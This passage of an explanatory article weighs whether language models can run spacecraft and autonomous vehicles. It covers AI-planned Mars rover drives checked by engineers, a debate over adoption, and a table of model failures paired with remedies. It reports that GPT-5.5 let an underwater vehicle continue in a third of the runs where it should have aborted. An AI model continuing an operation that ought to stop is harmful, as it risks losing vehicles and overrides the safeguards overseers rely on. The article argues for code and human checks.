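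Anthropic's Claude, a language model, has also planned routes for a real spacecraft. The Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along them on Mars on 8 and 10 December 2025, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slopes, then placed the waypoints that human planners normally choose. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude also wrote the commands. Before sending them, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

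None of these organisations describes a language model commanding a live spacecraft without a check by people or other software. The Mars drives come closest, but the check there was far more thorough than an operator could manage by reading the model's explanation.

### Is the industry too slow, or AI too unreliable?

Martin Halliwell, a partner at an investment firm that specialises in space companies, wants the industry to adopt AI faster. In *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that constellations are becoming too large for people to manage and asks whether the industry will let AI help. Earlier in the year, he warned that companies that cling to the old way of working may never catch up (Halliwell, 2026). His firm could profit from faster adoption, though that doesn't make his argument about the size of constellations wrong.

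*Science News* has published the opposing case. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep travellers safe. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, summarises the worry that AI handles unprecedented events poorly, in a field where one software error can cause deaths or the loss of a spacecraft. In this view, AI should process the data and human experts should make the final decisions.

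Halliwell's point about scale is a strong argument for automation but a weak one for language models, since a program can run the power-system tree without one. Exceptions create the pressure to use a model because nobody has written rules for them, but they are also the cases that worry the sceptics.

In the underwater experiment, GPT-5.5 usually included the true cause among its top three diagnoses without any rule for that fault, which a fixed set of alarms could not do. But in a third of the runs where it should have aborted, it let the vehicle continue. Stronger models are now available and might make better decisions, but someone would have to show that on the same kind of test.

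Whether a model is worth using also depends on what it would replace. If a satellite's operators can wait for the next contact, an expert can examine the data, and there is little reason to give that up. A message from Titan to Earth and its reply take about two hours and 40 minutes, so the alternative there is a fixed rule or a protective safe mode. A model could be worth using on Titan even if it made more mistakes than an expert, provided it did better than the rule and code prevented it from doing anything irreversible. The number of decisions a model can make between human reviews therefore depends on the spacecraft.

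### Which failures a tree, code or a person would prevent

A better prompt won't fix all of these failures. Some come from missing instructions, others from giving the model work that a program does better, and a few from unresolved questions.

| Failure | Best remedy | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads "each load" as "all loads" | Better tree | State the meaning and the next step |
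| Two models correct a clock when waiting is better | Better tree | Allow a correction only if it saves more time than it takes |
| A model blames an elevator that is working | Code | Compare the commanded and measured positions |
| GPT-5.5 continues a dive with the elevator at its stop | Code | Calculate the remaining control and block "continue" |
| Models skip whole engineering domains | Code | Ask about one domain at a time and refuse to go on without an answer |
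| A satellite reuses a repair that didn't work | Code | Check the readings after the repair before storing it |
| GPT-4 draws the wrong gate in a plant map | Human judgement | Have someone who knows the plant review the map |
| A model runs all the science on too little power | Human judgement | Decide how much risk the observations are worth |
| A fault fits none of the known causes | Human judgement | Gather more evidence and use knowledge from outside the telemetry |

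Several of these need more than one remedy. Code can compare the eight-minute correction with the observing time it would save, but only after someone has estimated both. A program can shed load on the Titan buoy when power runs short, but scientists have to decide which instruments matter most. In the underwater test, code could block "continue", but engineers would have to choose how long the elevator may stay at its stop before the vehicle aborts.

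Human judgement can come before the fault. A vehicle under ice can't contact its owners, so they have to decide before the dive whether they would rather lose the mission or the vehicle, and write that choice into the rules. The hardest faults to prepare for are those that require a decision nobody anticipated. A model may still suggest a useful cause for such a fault, but until someone can examine that suggestion, code should limit the vehicle to actions that keep it recoverable.
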